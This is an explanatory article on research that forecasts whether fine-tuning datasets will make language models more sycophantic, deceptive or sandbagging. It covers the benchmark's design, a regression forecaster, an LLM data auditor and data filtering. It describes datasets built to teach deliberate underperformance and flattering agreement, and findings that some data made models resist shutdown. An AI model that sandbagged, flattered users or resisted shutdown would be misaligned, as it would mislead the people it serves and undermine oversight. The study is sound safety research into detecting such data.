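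In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen Yueh-Han, Lee and colleagues built AlignmentForecastBench to measure how well such predictions work. Each question is about one model, one fine-tuning dataset and one failure mode, which is a kind of misbehaviour such as sycophancy or deception. The forecaster estimates the probability that training on the dataset will make the model misbehave in that way clearly more often. The 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes allow 8,704 possible questions, but the benchmark has just over 5,000 because the researchers didn't train every model on every dataset.

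### What counts as an increase

Ten of the datasets each show one failure mode in one field. In one, the assistant gives confident financial forecasts without admitting any doubt. In another, it helps with programming but deliberately gives shallow solutions, which is known as sandbagging. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and GPT-5 kept those that contained the flaw but would probably not be flagged by a safety reviewer. Six more contain correct answers to questions on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 start from Dolci's instruction data or from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and flawed examples make up between 0 and 50% of each.

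For each failure mode, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer out of four. In one sycophancy question, a user says that putting their entire savings into high-risk investments is bold and smart, and the misaligned answer enthusiastically agrees. Every model answers each question 20 times, before and after fine-tuning, and its score is the share of misaligned answers.

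An increase counts only if it passes two tests. The first is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the scores on the same questions before and after fine-tuning and requires a p-value below 0.05. With 200 questions, an average rise of only half a percentage point can pass. The average rise must therefore also exceed

τ = μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change when the same model trains on the six harmless question-and-answer datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that at most 5% of results from harmless data would exceed the threshold by mistake. Suppose harmless data raises a model's deception score by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. The threshold is then 1 point, and a rise of 0.8 points doesn't count even if it is statistically significant.

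This resembles the requirement that a dataset's effect must exceed seed variation, except that the harmless runs also use different data. The researchers simulated asking the questions again and found that about 2% of the test labels would change. But the simulation doesn't cover randomness in the training, and some of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found disappeared on retraining.

The benchmark's test set combines the five strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with nine datasets. The forecaster learns from the other 12 models and 20 different datasets. A developer would face the same situation when using results from older models to screen new data for a stronger one. The failure mode increased in 95 of the 426 test questions (22%). Six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat, which limits the variety of the questions.

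### Scoring a forecast

The table shows three imaginary forecasters who answer the same five questions. The failure mode increased in the first two cases but not in the other three.

| Forecaster | Case 1 (yes) | Case 2 (yes) | Case 3 (no) | Case 4 (no) | Case 5 (no) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Alarmist | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.83 | 0.29 |
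| Constant | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

AUROC is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. There are six such pairs here. The cautious forecaster ranks five of them correctly, because only case 2 ranks below a negative case, so its AUROC is 5/6. The alarmist ranks the cases in the same order and gets the same AUROC. The constant forecaster ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

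The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is either 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. The cautious forecaster's score is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1²)/5, or about 0.17. The alarmist ranks the cases well but has a worse Brier score than the constant forecaster.

The failure mode increased in about 25% of the benchmark's training questions. Forecasting 25% for every test question would give a Brier score of about 0.17, so a useful forecaster has to score lower than that.

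### Four signals and a regression

The best forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* combines four numbers, all available before the target model trains on the dataset:

- α is how often the failure mode increased across the training questions.
- γ is how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure mode.
- B is the largest value of γ for any of the failure modes, so it measures the dataset's strongest push towards misbehaviour of any kind.
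- b is how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answer.

Two language models produce γ. GPT-5, the auditor, uses tools to sample 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and to search for words. It writes a report of at most 200 words on any harmful patterns, their frequency, and any cue that seems to trigger them. For the sycophantic business advice, it reported that 98–100% of the responses validated the user's premise. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the examples, and scores from 0 to 100 how strongly the dataset pushes towards each failure mode. The researchers average five of these scores.

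A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, p is 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, p rises to 48%. If α is also one standard deviation above average, meaning the failure mode increases unusually often, p is 71%.

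The regression can't reliably separate the effects of γ and B because they are almost perfectly correlated. This makes it hard to interpret the negative weight on γ, which oddly lowers the forecast for the failure mode that a dataset demonstrates. Leaving out γ made the forecasts very slightly better. The researchers chose a simple regression because more flexible methods fitted the weaker models well but did worse on the stronger ones.

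### How well the forecasts worked

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Regression on the four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Three leading models, given results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on the training questions | 0.68 |
| Leading models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Target models forecasting their own behaviour | 0.45 |

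The regression had a Brier score of 0.134, clearly better than the 0.17 for always forecasting 25%. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same signals, it ranked the cases well but gave poor probabilities, as the alarmist did. Its ranking was almost as good as the regression's, but its Brier score was 0.206.

Models forecasting their own behaviour did worse than guessing. The target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may be worse at forecasting in general rather than especially bad at predicting themselves.

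The researchers report a standard error of about 0.03 for the AUROC of 0.801, but they calculated it as if the 426 questions were independent, and questions that share a dataset or a model are not. When they instead divided the models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The forecaster therefore performs better than chance, but how much better depends a lot on the models and datasets used to test it.

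The auditor also had an advantage because the flaws in the ten targeted datasets were ones GPT-5 could detect. GPT-5 had already confirmed that each response contained the intended flaw. The benchmark contains nothing like the number sequences that pass on a preference for owls, where reading the data probably wouldn't help. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes another hard case, in which every training example is appropriate in its own context. After fine-tuning on such data, models' misalignment on questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. An auditor that checks individual examples for bad behaviour could easily classify this data as harmless.

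### Using results from weaker models

A developer could also train weaker models on the dataset first, like the small proxies used in pretraining. The researchers tested this by giving three leading models a table of how weaker models had changed after fine-tuning on the same data. The leading models' AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model, and using more than about seven didn't help further.

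The regression did better than the leading models, even though it used no results from the dataset being forecast. However, its weights were fitted to past outcomes, while the leading models had to estimate how much weight to give the table. A regression that combined the four signals with results from weaker models might do better than either.

Past runs also help language models predict how a training run will go. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave models a run's settings and the first 20% of its curve, and asked them to predict the rest. Adding related runs to the prompt reduced the error on loss curves by 39%. But no method reliably identified runs that would later fail. Forecasting the typical course of training may be much easier than forecasting rare bad outcomes.

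### Can models tell what a dataset will do?

Direct prompting worked much better in a later experiment by Ye and colleagues. They took 64 of their datasets with surprising side effects and asked 21 machine-learning researchers to choose which of eight behaviours each dataset would encourage. Many datasets encouraged several behaviours, so a random guess had a 50% chance of naming one of them. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%.

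The 86% somewhat overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasting ability, because the model often answered that a dataset would make models resist shutdown, which was true of two-thirds of the datasets. When only the behaviour each dataset was designed for counted as correct, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing. On AlignmentForecastBench, however, the same model was right only 48.8% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

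In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, every dataset is known to have an effect, and the reader only has to identify which one. In AlignmentForecastBench, by contrast, the reader has to predict whether an effect will be large enough to pass a threshold, and usually it isn't. Language models may therefore be fairly good at predicting the direction of a dataset's effect but bad at predicting its size. This would explain why it helps to have a model read the data but use a regression to calculate the probability. An obvious next step is to test the four-signal forecaster on the 6,575 datasets from Ye and colleagues, 20% of which all three of their language-model readers got wrong.

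### Datasets with the same forecast

In the benchmark's training questions, the dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in whether a failure mode increased, the target model for 19%, and the failure mode for 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, or from noise in the labels. So datasets have effects that carry over between models, which gives some support to using a single measure of similarity. But if much of the 40% comes from those combinations rather than from noise, a measure that ignores the model will often be wrong.

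Datasets that increased one failure mode usually increased many. The signal B, a dataset's strongest push towards any failure mode, correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that increased after fine-tuning. By this measure, a dataset of sycophantic business advice and one of sandbagged code could be similar, even though their topics and flaws differ.

The current forecasts wouldn't work well as a distance between two datasets, measured by comparing the 16 probabilities each dataset gets for the same model. For a given model and failure mode, α and b are the same for both datasets, so only γ and B can differ. In the slightly better version without γ, any two datasets with equal B get the same forecast for every failure mode, so the distance would depend only on how harmful each dataset is overall.

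When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the ten targeted datasets, each one increased its intended failure mode the most. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ substantially in which behaviours had changed. Two datasets with equal forecasts may therefore produce models that misbehave in different ways.

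The forecaster also does little to distinguish between models, because only b depends on the target model and it has a small weight. On its own, b had an AUROC of 0.41. The researchers used it as the closest available substitute for Wang and colleagues' activation method, which they couldn't run on commercial models. Like the activation-based forecasts, the four signals don't account for the training method. The researchers accurately describe their system as mostly an estimator of how hazardous a dataset is.

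Choosing between datasets requires comparing them on the same failure mode. The frequency α can't help with this because, for a given failure mode, it has the same value for every dataset. Its AUROC is 0.71 over all questions but exactly 0.5 within a single failure mode. Combining α with b gives an AUROC of 0.70 within a failure mode, and adding the two signals from reading the data raises it to 0.79.

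### Removing the examples that cause harm

If a forecast identifies a harmful pattern, a developer could remove the examples that show it. The researchers automated this in rounds. In each round, their system forecasts the risk of each failure mode. If any risk is higher than it would be for harmless data, a language model classifier, given the forecast and the reasons for it, removes examples that show the behaviour. The rounds continue until no risk is higher than it would be for harmless data.

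The forecasts helped the classifier find more of the flawed examples in a mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and sandbagged code. However, it still found only 21% of the sandbagged examples, up from 2% without the forecasts.

The main test used 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. Forecast-based filtering removed 244 of them. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned multiple-choice answers, averaged over 15 failure modes, with any decrease counted as zero. The last column shows the results of removing 244 conversations at random instead.

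| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 points | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced misalignment in all three models, and slightly in a fourth, Qwen3.5-9B, but removing random conversations worked better for GPT-4.1. The researchers consider a change of half a point too small to matter for a single failure mode, and only the reduction for Qwen3.5-4B was larger than that. Even that result is hard to interpret, because removing random conversations doubled the same model's misalignment. There is no obvious reason why losing a random quarter of ordinary conversations would have such a large effect, so much of the difference may be variation between training runs.

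Filtering had a clearer effect when there was more to remove. When sycophantic business advice replaced 10% of the conversations, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% for Nemotron-3 Super.

They also audited GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one language model holds long conversations with the target and another scores how concerning the target's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. They ran 1,500 audits for each version of the data. The average score was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data, and 2.91 after forecast-based filtering. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant. Once they accounted for scores being similar within each failure mode, neither differed significantly from the original model's score, so there may have been no harm for the filter to prevent.

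The multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate some effects. The original models chose the misaligned answer about 3% of the time, but random answers would be misaligned 25% of the time, so a model that fine-tuning has only made worse at following questions could look misaligned. Comparing the results with those from harmless data should reveal some of these cases, but not those where the flawed data damages a model's abilities more. Domingues and colleagues therefore measure capability and coherence alongside misalignment.

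### Screening and outside audits

The most direct use of these forecasts is to screen data before training. A developer could revise a dataset several times without creating a misaligned model. The researchers think this would matter most where AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments with no person there to notice a problem. Forecasts could also help outside auditors who examine a company's training pipeline, as the evaluation group Apollo Research has proposed.

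The forecaster could also be used under rules that make companies publish their training data but not their weights, as in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Outsiders couldn't use activation-based methods then, but they could still read the data. They might not need to query the model either, since leaving out b lowers the forecaster's AUROC only from 0.797 to 0.782.

The forecasts aren't yet accurate enough to rely on alone. The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. If it were right 70% of the time for both kinds of case, and 22 of 100 questions involved a real increase, it would raise about 15 correct alarms and 23 false ones, and miss the other 7 increases. This might be good enough to decide which datasets to test on a small model.

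All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so it isn't known whether the method works for pretraining or reinforcement learning. Larger datasets are also harder to read. If one example in a thousand is flawed, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no flawed examples. The auditor can also search for particular words, but this only helps if it searches for the right ones.
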